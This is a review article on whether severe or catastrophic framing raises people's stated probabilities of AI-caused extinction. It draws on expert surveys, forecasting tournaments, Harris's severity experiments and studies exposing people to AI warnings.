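# Evidence on whether catastrophic framing raises stated probabilities of AI disaster

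## What is being asked and what would count as evidence

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will destroy humanity, or come close to it, mostly come from asking people for a number. The answers are high for such an event and vary considerably with who is asked. In the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a repeated survey of researchers who publish at leading AI venues, 2,778 people responded (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). They gave a median probability of about 5% that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 people together for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The AI experts among them gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate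 short-run forecasts, gave a median of 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's estimates.

Such figures, known as p(doom), have since spread beyond specialist circles. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* cited this alongside the 10–20% estimate from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, and said that almost nobody would accept such a risk from a plane or a drug.

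One explanation of the high figures is that the end of humanity is about the worst thing a person can imagine, and its badness may raise the probability people give it, whatever the evidence about AI. If so, part of the 5% reflects dread, and it is a mistake to read the whole figure as a forecast.

In the AI debate, the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* comes closest to this hypothesis. It quotes the tournament medians and dismisses them as "a reflection of how much different samples of participants fret about AI", but the mechanisms it then lists are different. The first is that the people who become AI researchers are those who believe AI can change the world. The second is that a high number has become a way to signal commitment within the AI safety community. The third is that the logarithmic scoring rule, which some forecasting sites use, penalizes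 errors unevenly. A forecaster who says zero and is wrong takes an infinite penalty, while one who says 1% when the true chance is one in a million loses almost nothing, so a forecaster unsure between zero and 1% should lean high. But that would inflate forecasts of any rare event, including a harmless one, because the effect depends on how rare the event is rather than how bad it is.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints about the ESPAI survey questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them because he thinks asking about extinction this way promotes the idea that AI threatens it. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered but later regretted it, saying the questions named no mechanism by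 which extinction would happen. Both objections are about framing, but neither is a claim that people give an outcome a higher probability simply because it is very bad.

Yudkowsky (2008) suggested that the error may run the other way, with people underestimating the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. The direction of the supposed bias therefore remains an open question until someone measures it.

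### Credence, severity and framing

A *credence* is how probable a person thinks something is, on a scale from 0 to 100%. A *stated credence* is the number the person reports, which can differ from their actual credence. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) points out that people make predictions for many reasons besides accuracy, such as attention or reputation. Someone can also round up out of caution, as an engineer might when understating a danger would do much more harm than overstating it.

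A *severity effect* is a rise in the judged probability of an outcome caused by how bad the outcome is, with the evidence held fixed. The evidence must be held fixed because a person who thinks catastrophe is more likely after reading a frightening paper full of good arguments has new evidence, so the change may be rational.

*Catastrophic framing* means presenting AI risk through its worst outcomes, in a question, a news item or an argument. The framing is the writer's choice, and a severity effect is one of its possible results. "Framing" covers at least four different changes, and the same rise in stated probabilities should be interpreted differently depending on which change was made.

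**Naming a worse outcome.** Two groups judge the same event on the same evidence, but one group learns that the consequences would be worse. If that group gives higher probabilities, only the difference in severity can explain it. None of the other three changes isolates the effect of severity.

A warning can also carry information. Hubinger's post supported a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios. Anyone who read the exchange learned that the head of alignment research at a leading AI company puts the chance of extinction within a decade above one in ten and thinks the company has no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent system under control. A reader who then raises their own estimate may be frightened, or may be updating sensibly on testimony from someone well placed to know, and an observer can't tell which from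 the rise alone.

A change in wording can change which event a question is about. ESPAI randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The basic one asked about future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment. Another limited this to the next 100 years, and the third limited the cause to human inability to control advanced AI. These are different events, so a careful respondent could give each a different number without any bias. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's lead researcher, says the team deliberately made the outcome broader than extinction to include scenarios that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. It adds that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does. Some ESPAI questions, as Dietterich complains, also told respondents to assume that a machine able to outperform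 humans at every task will eventually exist. An answer given on that assumption is a conditional probability, and it should be higher than the unconditional one for anyone who doubts the machine will arrive and thinks the danger depends on it.

**Changing the answer format.** Researchers can ask for a percentage, a choice among bins, or odds of the form "1 in X". AI Impacts acknowledges an experiment in which asking for odds and giving some examples of rare events lowered extinction estimates by nearly six orders of magnitude. Extinction is equally bad in either format, so the severity of the outcome can't explain the difference.

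Comparisons outside controlled experiments tend to mix several of these differences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, using a question adapted from ESPAI. Before the event began, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers who had answered the original question. The paper notes that the audience was self-selected, the question had an added parenthetical containing the word "unimpeded", respondents chose from bins instead of giving any number, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. Both groups judged much the same outcome, so there is no reason to attribute any of the 34-percentage-point gap to severity.

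### What a clean test needs

Comparing people's probability estimates for a mild event and a terrible one doesn't isolate the effect of severity, because the events also differ in other ways. In a 2009 doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, Adam Harris points out that very bad events are mostly rarer than moderately bad ones, and that some bad events, such as accidents and fires, seem more common than they are because the media report them so much. Harris gives the example of radiographers who overestimated the chance that a lesion was a malignant tumour. Severity could explain this, but malignant tumours are also uncommon and people generally overestimate low frequencies, so rarity explains the result just as well.

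Betting experiments have a related defect. A person's bet depends on both the probability and the value of the outcome, so an experimenter who sees only the bet can't infer one without assuming the other. Harris's remedy was to ask for numerical estimates, give everyone the same objective basis for them, and vary only the description of the consequences. *Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) reports experiments with this design. More severe consequences raised the estimates in some of them, apparently only where human action could still affect the outcome.

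For AI, the requirement has three parts. Both groups must get the same evidence. They must also get the same causal path from the present to the outcome, because a vivid description of doom usually includes one, and spelling out one way an event could happen tends to raise its judged probability (psychologists call this the unpacking effect). Finally, the event must be equally broad in both versions, so that it has no more ways to come true in one than in the other.

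An invented example shows that this is feasible. Suppose an AI program controls the valves in a building, and every participant reads that it failed in 3 of 200 trials. Half of them also read that the building is empty, and the other half read that it is a hospital full of patients. All of them then estimate the chance that the program fails tonight. If the hospital group gives higher estimates, that is a severity effect, provided the experimenter has ruled out other assumptions participants might make, such as that hospitals buy better software.

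An ordinary survey about extinction can't take this form. There are no 200 trials, so respondents rely on their own evidence, which differs from person to person. Worse, there is no mild version of extinction to give to the other half of the sample, because the outcome is less bad only if more people survive, and that is a different event.

Researchers also cannot wait to see whether the numbers were too high. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the subject as "an extreme-stakes domain with slow accuracy feedback", which understates the problem for extinction. A forecaster's record on other questions is of limited help, because a person could overstate every remote danger by a factor of a thousand and still have an excellent record. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares two imaginary forecasters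 whose events have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take roughly a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which averages squared errors.

### Why falling numbers prove little

Comparing the probabilities people give to increasingly bad outcomes is a poor test for a severity effect, because those probabilities should fall as the outcomes get worse, and they almost always will. In the XPT, for example, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the human population below 5,000. For practical purposes every extinction is also a catastrophe, so a coherent person must give extinction the same probability or a lower one.

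Stated probabilities can fall as outcomes get worse and still be inflated. Suppose someone's true credences are 10% for an AI catastrophe and 2% for extinction, but the horror of extinction leads this person to report 4% for it. The answers still fall as the outcome gets worse and break no rule of probability, even though the extinction figure is double what the person believes. That figure could reach 10%, five times the true credence, before the two answers contradicted each other, and it could go higher if dread had also raised the catastrophe figure. The only sign of inflation is that extinction now makes up two-fifths of the probability of catastrophe instead of one-fifth, and nobody knows the right fraction.

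Random assignment doesn't separate the effect of severity from the effect of asking about a narrower event. If half of a sample judges the probability of catastrophe and the other half judges the probability of extinction, the experimenter sees only a difference of minus 6 points. The data don't show how much of that difference arises because extinction is only one kind of catastrophe (minus 8) and how much comes from severity (plus 2). A higher figure for extinction than for catastrophe would prove that the estimates were inconsistent, but a severity effect would have to be very large to produce one, and the unpacking effect could produce it too.

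Newer projects have the same structure. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI at several levels of severity, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses, which would be a useful check on those forecasts and perhaps teach them something about the larger ones. But a severity effect, if there is one, should be strongest for the largest losses, where this check isn't available.

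### Probable, or worth acting on

A person can think extinction from AI unlikely and still want a great deal done about it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of an AI safety institute without sharing its founder's level of worry. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That figure is the same whether the risk starts at 1% or at 20%. But the argument requires some reason to think the work would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, and that may be the harder thing to show.

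With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk of AI disaster seems to justify drastic measures. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* cautions against this reasoning and argues that the 1% needs a proper basis. Supporters and critics of the reasoning can still agree that severity should affect the decision. But if severity has already raised the probability estimate, it is counted twice.

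Harris illustrates the double counting with an umbrella. Getting wet has a value of −100 and carrying an umbrella a value of −10, so the umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 10%. Suppose someone believes the chance is 6%, but their dislike of getting wet pushes their estimate to 12%. They carry the umbrella, although by their own beliefs and values they should leave it at home. Their dislike of getting wet belongs in the −100, but they have also counted it in the 12%.

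For the same reason, an answer about worry or priorities is poor evidence about credence. Somebody who calls AI extinction a global priority may have 20% in mind, or 0.1% and a large number of lives. The studies that bear on the hypothesis therefore differ a good deal in what they can establish:

| Kind of study | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments that vary only how bad an outcome is | Whether severity alone moves a stated credence | Whether the same happens with AI, where nobody has an objective probability to start from |
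| Experiments with warnings of AI catastrophe | Whether warnings move stated credences | Whether dread or new information moved them |
| Randomly varied question wordings | How far answers depend on the event described | A severity effect, if the breadth or cause of the event changes too |
| Answer-format experiments | How much of a number comes from the way of asking | Anything about severity, since the outcome stays the same |
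| Public polls | How common high and low estimates are | Why people hold them |
| Comparisons of domain experts with superforecasters | How large the gap is and whether discussion closes it | That the stakes cause it, since both groups judge the same outcome |

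## Laboratory experiments that vary only how bad an outcome is

The experiments that come closest to isolating the effect of severity are not about AI. The main ones are five that Harris and colleagues published in 2009. Harris's thesis describes them at length, along with two more that found no effect and that the article omits.

### Poisonous apples and falling bombs

Participants saw a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, each representing an apple tree. Grey trees had good apples and yellow trees had bad ones. Half the participants read that a bad apple was fatally poisonous, and the other half that it was sour. All estimated the chance that the farmer's daughter would get a bad apple if she picked one at random. The correct answer was the share of yellow cells, which was under 5% in one grid, 50% in another and over 90% in the third. Participants could have counted the cells, but the size of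 the grid discouraged it, and Harris excluded anyone who took 15 minutes or more.

People who read about poison gave higher estimates. In the first experiment, which had 73 people after exclusions, the published statistics imply an average gap of about 5 percentage points across the three grids. An exact repeat with 100 people gave a little under 3 points. In both experiments, however, the stories differed in more than how bad the apples were. Only the poison story described a young girl who kept picking apples despite her father's warnings. A third experiment, with 227 people, used more similar stories and still produced a gap of about 3 points.

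Harris then tried a different story and did not find the effect again. In this story, a bomber short of fuel has to drop its bomb somewhere inside a circle on a map. The bomb is harmless if it lands in the river but explodes if it hits land, which is either a crowded city or empty fields. In two versions of this experiment, with 61 and 110 people, probability estimates did not differ significantly between the city and the fields.

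Harris's explanation was control, since the farmer could still keep the daughter out of the orchard, but the pilot had no decision left to make by the time anyone estimated where the bomb would fall. To test this, Harris gave 192 people the poison story with one of two endings. In one, the farmer had run out of ways to keep the daughter away. In the other, the farmer was deciding whether to put up an electric fence, which might hurt her, and wanted an estimate to help decide. Readers of the fence story gave estimates about 3 points higher on average, though not on the grid where nearly all the trees were poisonous. A child's death is equally bad in both stories, so dread of the outcome can't explain the difference.

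The last published experiment varied both severity and control. Participants read that debris from air force training flights might fall on a town or on wasteland, and that the air force either wanted an estimate while it was choosing a site or had no other airspace to use. Among the 205 people analysed, severity raised estimates when there was still a choice of site and had no detectable effect when there wasn't. The evidence that control matters is weaker than this result suggests, because the direct test of whether control changes the effect of severity was not significant. Harris relied instead on separate comparisons and on a test of the exact pattern he had predicted. The statistic printed for the key comparison is labelled significant but is too small to be, although the other figures suggest a misprint. The bomber experiments add little evidence, because each had so few people that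 it was more likely to miss a real 3-point gap than to detect it.

### Later experiments, with dice and real money

Some later results fit the control explanation badly. In *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) tested whether people think bad events are less likely to happen to themselves than to others. They found no sign of that, but three of their experiments also varied how bad the event was.

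In one of these experiments, 389 people judged the chance of rolling at least two sixes in four rolls of a die, a result that would either cost the player $100 or have no consequence. They also judged the chance that a container dropped from the air would land in a city's water supply and either kill thousands of people or make the water taste slightly different. Estimates were higher for the severe versions, and a statistical model with a severity effect fitted the data 13 times better than one without it.

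The container scenario closely resembles the bomb scenario. The container lands at random, and nobody in the story is asking for advice. If severity affects estimates only when someone can still act on them, it should have made no difference here. Readers may have imagined that somebody could call off the drop, but they could have imagined something similar about the bomber.

In another experiment, 200 people estimated the chance that a player would draw the only red counter from a bag of six at least once in four draws, putting the counter back each time. The average estimate was 45.7% when drawing the red counter would cost the player £5 of real money, and 37.2% when nothing was at stake. The true chance is about 52%, so the possible loss raised the average estimate but also made it more accurate.

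When Harris and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found no overall effect of severity among the 189 people analysed. Many players in the original had expected to hand back the £5 even if they won, so the repeat did more to convince its players that they could keep the money. The researchers attributed the difference between the two results to chance, and an analysis of both experiments together gave no reason to think otherwise.

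| Experiment | People analysed | Severe or neutral outcome | Effect of severity on estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 73 | Poisonous or sour apple | About 5 points higher |
| Orchard, repeated | 100 | Poisonous or sour apple | Just under 3 points higher |
| Orchard, more similar stories | 227 | Poisonous or sour apple | About 3 points higher |
| Bomber | 61 | Bomb on city or fields | Not significant |
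| Bomber, map with grid | 110 | Bomb on city or fields | Not significant |
| Falling debris | 205 | Debris on town or wasteland | About 2.5 points higher |
| Dice and container | 389 | Lost $100 or no loss; deadly or odd-tasting water | Higher, by about a third of a standard deviation |
| Counters | 200 | Lost £5 or no loss | 8.5 points higher |
| Counters, repeated | 189 | Lost £5 or no loss | Not significant |

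A severity effect probably exists, but it is small and inconsistent. The 8.5-point gap is the largest in the table and also one of the least certain, since the data are compatible with a gap of anywhere from about 2 to 15 points.

### Words for probabilities

In a separate group of experiments, people put a number on somebody else's description of how likely something is. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, gives the example of a doctor who mentions "a slight chance" of either gastric disturbances or skin cancer. Most people gave the phrase a higher number for gastric disturbances, which are much more common. But among people who thought they were equally likely to get either, the number was higher for skin cancer.

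Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating environmental risks*, controlled for the difference in frequency by using a single event, a rise in sea level described as "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". They varied whether the rise would make an island disappear or whether high cliffs protected the island. People took the phrase to mean a higher probability when the island would disappear, according to Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*.

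However, interpreting a speaker's words is a different task from judging how likely an event is. Harris cites Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), who argue that people often use words like "possibly" out of tact. A patient told that they will "possibly" develop a serious illness may suspect that the doctor is softening bad news, and so sensibly assume a higher probability. The earlier findings also conflict. Harris points out that Weber and Hilton (1990) found a reliable effect only in four medical scenarios, including a decision about a flu vaccination.

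Liefgreen and colleagues tested the opposite direction, from numbers to words, on 363 weather professionals in Southeast Asia. They gave each forecaster a numerical probability, such as 10–30%, that heavy rain or flooding would have a particular impact. The forecaster then chose a warning from a grid with one axis for likelihood and another for severity. Forecasters could use the severity axis to show that an impact was severe, but they still tended to choose a higher likelihood category for severe impacts.

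The results by country are hard to explain. In the pilot study, the effect appeared in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. In the main study, it appeared in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines. Liefgreen and colleagues tentatively suggest that the Malaysian and Philippine forecasters were less affected because they took the survey in English, but the Philippine forecasters in the pilot had also taken it in English. The forecasters were also choosing a public warning, which is partly a decision about how to get people to act. When the researchers asked directly whether a more severe impact should get a higher likelihood rating, most forecasters said no.

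Harris, Kau and Liefgreen (2024), in *Subjective Probability Increases Across Communication Chains*, argue that these conversions can push a probability up as people pass it on. That could well happen to AI risk estimates in conversation or in the press, but it can't explain the high figures in surveys and tournaments, where respondents give their own numbers directly.

### Why severity might raise an estimate

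Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed that high stakes arouse people emotionally, and that they mistake this arousal for a sense that the outcome is likely. If so, both very good and very bad outcomes should seem more likely. De Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, could not reproduce the earlier results, and their combined analysis favoured no effect. Harris had also found no such effect in four experiments with good outcomes. There is currently little reason to believe the arousal theory, though a test by another group would be useful because Harris helped to develop the rival explanation.

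The rival explanation is that people allow for the harm a wrong estimate could do, which often differs between guessing too high and guessing too low. In Weber's skin cancer example, a patient who underestimates the risk may skip check-ups and die, whereas one who overestimates it has a few unnecessary check-ups, so the patient has a reason to err on the high side. De Moliere, in *Interdependence of utility and probability estimates*, compared this explanation with the arousal theory and also favoured this one.

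Suppose someone thinks that the true rate of some failure could be anything from 0 to 10%, with every value equally likely. The cost of an error is proportional to its size, but an underestimate costs nine times as much as an equally large overestimate. If this person reports r%, the expected cost is proportional to

9(10 − r)² + r²,

which is smallest when r = 9. At 9%, the true rate has a 10% chance of being higher and a 90% chance of being lower, so the nine-to-one odds exactly balance the nine-to-one costs. If both errors cost the same, the balance falls at 5%. A person with these beliefs should therefore report 9% when underestimates are this costly, even though the average of the possible rates is still 5%.

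This account explains why control might matter. If nobody can affect the outcome, an error in either direction does no harm, so there is no reason to estimate high. The account is also testable. Weber notes that, if it is right, estimates should be lower when overestimating does more harm than underestimating.

It is less clear whether people believe the higher number or only report it. Harris leans towards belief, partly because of a bargaining experiment by Bottom and Paese (1999). Buyers and sellers of a used truck privately estimated the other side's limit, and their estimates leaned in their own favour even though the other side never saw them. When they learned the true limits, some participants stuck to their estimates and concluded that their opponents were lying, so they evidently believed their numbers. But hoping for a good price differs from fearing a disaster, and Harris concedes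 that the question is difficult to settle.

### Could severity explain an eightfold gap?

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters' (3% against 0.38%). A severity effect of the size found in the laboratory could produce a gap this large if severity adds percentage points to an estimate, since adding 3 points to 0.38% gives about 3.4%. If severity multiplies the estimate instead, the effect is too small. In the most favourable example, the real-money experiment, it raised estimates by a factor of only about 1.2, which would turn 0.38% into 0.47%.

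The orchard experiments seem to favour an additive effect, since the gap did not vary significantly between the grids. But the answer scale went up in steps of 5 points, so participants could not choose anything between zero and 5%. People in the sour-apple groups, where the apples were not poisonous, gave an average estimate of 13% for the grid where the truth was under 5%. Harris and colleagues explain in the 2017 paper that this happens without any bias towards bad outcomes, because a guess about something near zero can be far too high but only slightly too low, so random errors push the average up. That error of at least 8 points is probably bigger than the effect of severity on any of the grids. The experiments are therefore too imprecise near zero to show whether severity would move an estimate from 0.4% to 3%.

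The superforecasters' estimates give a better reason to doubt that severity simply adds 3 points. They were also judging human extinction, and their median was 0.38%, which would be impossible if severity had added 3 points to their estimates. It would have to raise the experts' estimates by that much and the superforecasters' by much less, and these experiments give no reason to expect that difference.

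The unequal-costs account allows larger effects when people are less sure of the true rate. In the example above, with rates from 0 to 10%, the report could never be more than twice the average. Now suppose someone's beliefs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 10%, so that they find 0.01–0.1%, 0.1–1% and 1–10% equally plausible. The average is about 1.4%, which is the credence this person should have. With the same nine-to-one costs, they would report 5%, about three and a half times as high.

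Even then, an eightfold increase requires a person to treat underestimates as at least seven times as bad as overestimates, and usually a good deal worse than that. At a ratio of nine to one, for example, the person must see at least a one-in-ten chance that the true rate is as high as their report. That possibility alone contributes at least a tenth of the report to the average rate they expect, so the report can't exceed ten times that average, whatever their beliefs. At seven to one, the same argument gives a limit of eight times the average. For this to explain the whole gap, the experts would also have to shift their reports upward while the superforecasters did not.

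AI risk is much vaguer than a grid of apple trees, which leaves more room for severity to raise estimates. Liefgreen and colleagues expect a larger effect when forecasters have no stated probability to start from. But AI experts have thought about the question for far longer than the two or three minutes that a typical participant spent on the orchard. That should narrow the range of probabilities they find plausible, and so limit how far severity can raise their estimates. It may not help much, though, because experience with impact-based forecasting did not reduce the effect among the weather forecasters, even though they find out whether it rained.

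The consequences of error may also differ for AI. A researcher who expects policymakers to read a survey may give a high estimate for the same reason as someone advising the farmer about the fence. Another who worries more about looking foolish in front of colleagues may give a low one. Severity could also affect which evidence people look for. Someone who finds extinction frightening may read a lot about how AI could cause it and much less about why it might not. The orchard experiments could not have detected this, because every participant had all the evidence on the screen.

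## Experiments that expose people to warnings of AI catastrophe

Research on AI risk has mostly relied on looser experiments than the orchard and bomber experiments. Researchers show people a warning about AI in a headline, an article or a lecture, and measure whether their opinions change. The warnings usually change opinions slightly, but few of these studies have participants estimate a probability.

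### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest of these experiments. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three preregistered online studies with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with its opening text, about existential threats from AI. Another read five about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in subject.

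Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from the harms AI already causes, and found no consistent evidence that they do. The questions participants answered after reading the headlines determine what the experiments can show about how likely people think a catastrophe is.

In the February study, participants rated statements by "how likely you think it is AI will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. Hoes and Gilardi call this measure *capability*, and they came to suspect that it mixed up likelihood with impact. It also mixes up whether AI could cause a problem with whether it will. Someone can be sure that AI is capable of designing a deadly virus and still doubt that it ever will. To separate likelihood from impact, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in the May study to rate, on scales from 1 to 10, how likely each outcome was within ten years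 and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. They used all three measures in the June study.

The table lists the effects reported in the article's text for the existential headlines. The p-values are corrected for the large number of tests (the researchers preregistered 69 hypotheses), and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
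|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
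| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The text omits the most useful number here, the effect on how likely participants rated existential risks. A chart shows each group's average rating, but the case that warnings make catastrophe seem more likely depends on answers to the capability question.

That effect is small. A rise of 0.28 is 7% of the range of a five-point scale. The June effect is a little over 3% of the range of the ten-point scale and could easily be chance. Nobody can convert either figure into percentage points of probability, because the scales have no probabilities attached.

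The headlines about extinction also made AI seem more capable of causing everyday harms, by about two-thirds as much in February and half as much in June, although the June result was no longer statistically significant after the correction. Because stories about extinction contain little information about harms such as biased hiring software, some readers may just have come to see AI as more powerful, or as worse in general.

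None of the three questions was about how concerned people were, but Hoes and Gilardi summarise their results in terms of concern. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes respondents as "much more worried" about present risks. A review of how people humanise AI, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), also reports the finding as an increase in concern. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* objects that the lower ratings show only that people think existential risks are less likely, which doesn't mean they are less concerned.

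People rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms and of AI's benefits. Either they did not regard existential outcomes as much worse than immediate harms, in which case severity could have had little effect on their probability estimates, or a scale that stops at 10 is a poor measure of how bad the end of humanity would be.

### Before and after a warning

Two other projects did ask for probabilities. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of such risks, recruited 350 Americans and assigned 50 to each of seven news items about AI. *AI X-risk in the News* reports that the average probability people gave for human extinction caused by AI rose after every item, by about 4 to 11 percentage points. For several items the median rose much less than for the others, which suggests that a few people raised their estimates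 a lot.

The Observatory thinks trusted outlets were more persuasive. More than 80% of participants trusted The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time at least somewhat, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But Time published both the article that produced the largest rise and one of the two that produced the smallest. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article raised the average by 11 points, and Barten and Yampolskiy's raised it by about 4. With 50 readers per article, both that gap and the differences between outlets may be due to chance. The write-up describes no control group, so part of every rise could come from participants answering the same question twice in a survey that was plainly about AI and extinction.

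The survey at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026 had the same design. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments gathered beforehand, and the audience had another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports matched answers from 89 people who completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

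The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. That overstates the change, because with ranges 20 points wide, the median can only move in steps of 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

People also became more confident in their answers. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. People who raised their probabilities also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they were updating their beliefs. This is weak evidence, because spending an hour among worried people could have the same effect.

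The size of the shift depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average shift in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining person had heard nothing.) Familiarity had no significant relation to people's estimates before the event, so the differences between the groups emerged during it. Learning would produce this pattern, since people who had already heard the arguments had less left to learn. But newcomers were also picturing extinction by AI in detail for the first time, and fright would have the same effect. The survey also asked about familiarity only at the end, when people impressed by the talk might have decided that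 they had known very little beforehand.

Kestin and Soares had no control group, such as an audience asked the same questions before and after an unrelated lecture, and their audience was self-selected. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys, and 40 completed the first but not the second. If those 40 were mostly people the talk had failed to persuade, the true shift was smaller than reported. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue that the risk is high may feel some pressure to give a high estimate. Soares also had a stake in the result because he gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the paper.

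The question in both surveys included the assumption that AI companies would go ahead "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The assumption therefore doesn't explain the rise, but it means that the 70% median is not a forecast of what will happen. Suppose an attendee puts the risk at 70% on that assumption and at 10% if governments step in, which they think is as likely as not. Their overall estimate would be 40%.

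Ten self-described experts are too few to show how specialists respond to warnings. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate-level training or professional experience in machine learning and randomly assigned each of them one of four texts. Three were warnings: an excerpt from AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy that dealt mainly with other technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a Wired article about AI that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI.

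Field asked for agreement with nine statements before and after the reading, such as that catastrophic risks from AI "are generally overstated". Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the change could have been due to chance, and the frightening scenario had about as much effect as the Wired article. Field suggests that experts' worldviews are too settled for a short text to shift. That may be true, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, and a study that small would miss most effects of a realistic size. The results also don't show how the experts formed their views, and similar warnings may have persuaded some of them years earlier.

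### Disliking AI, or wanting to act

A warning can change what people think of AI without clearly changing their forecasts. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a packet of articles about catastrophic risks, mainly to check that a single reading session could shift opinions at all. Afterward, readers thought worse of AI's effect on society, and the data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. Readers also had less faith in safety testing. The result was inconclusive on whether humans could lose control of AI, the survey's closest question to one about catastrophe. However, the questions on testing and control differed before and after the reading, so changes in those answers are hard to interpret.

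*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined a different outcome, which was whether messages would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, the researchers showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time, 15 times, and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

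This doesn't show that people think extinction is unlikely. Someone who puts it at 10% might still find a message about their child more compelling, or might see no point in a petition against the end of the world. The method also only compares messages with each other, so the weakest theme could still persuade plenty of people. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also concern catastrophes, did better than those about existential risk, so severity alone does not explain the ranking.

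Trippenbach and colleagues argue that reminders of death make people defensive, and that defensive people dismiss the message. If so, describing a terrible outcome could lower the probability people give it. But the experiments that measured something close to probability mostly found increases after a warning, and the message test shows only that people passed over a message, not why.

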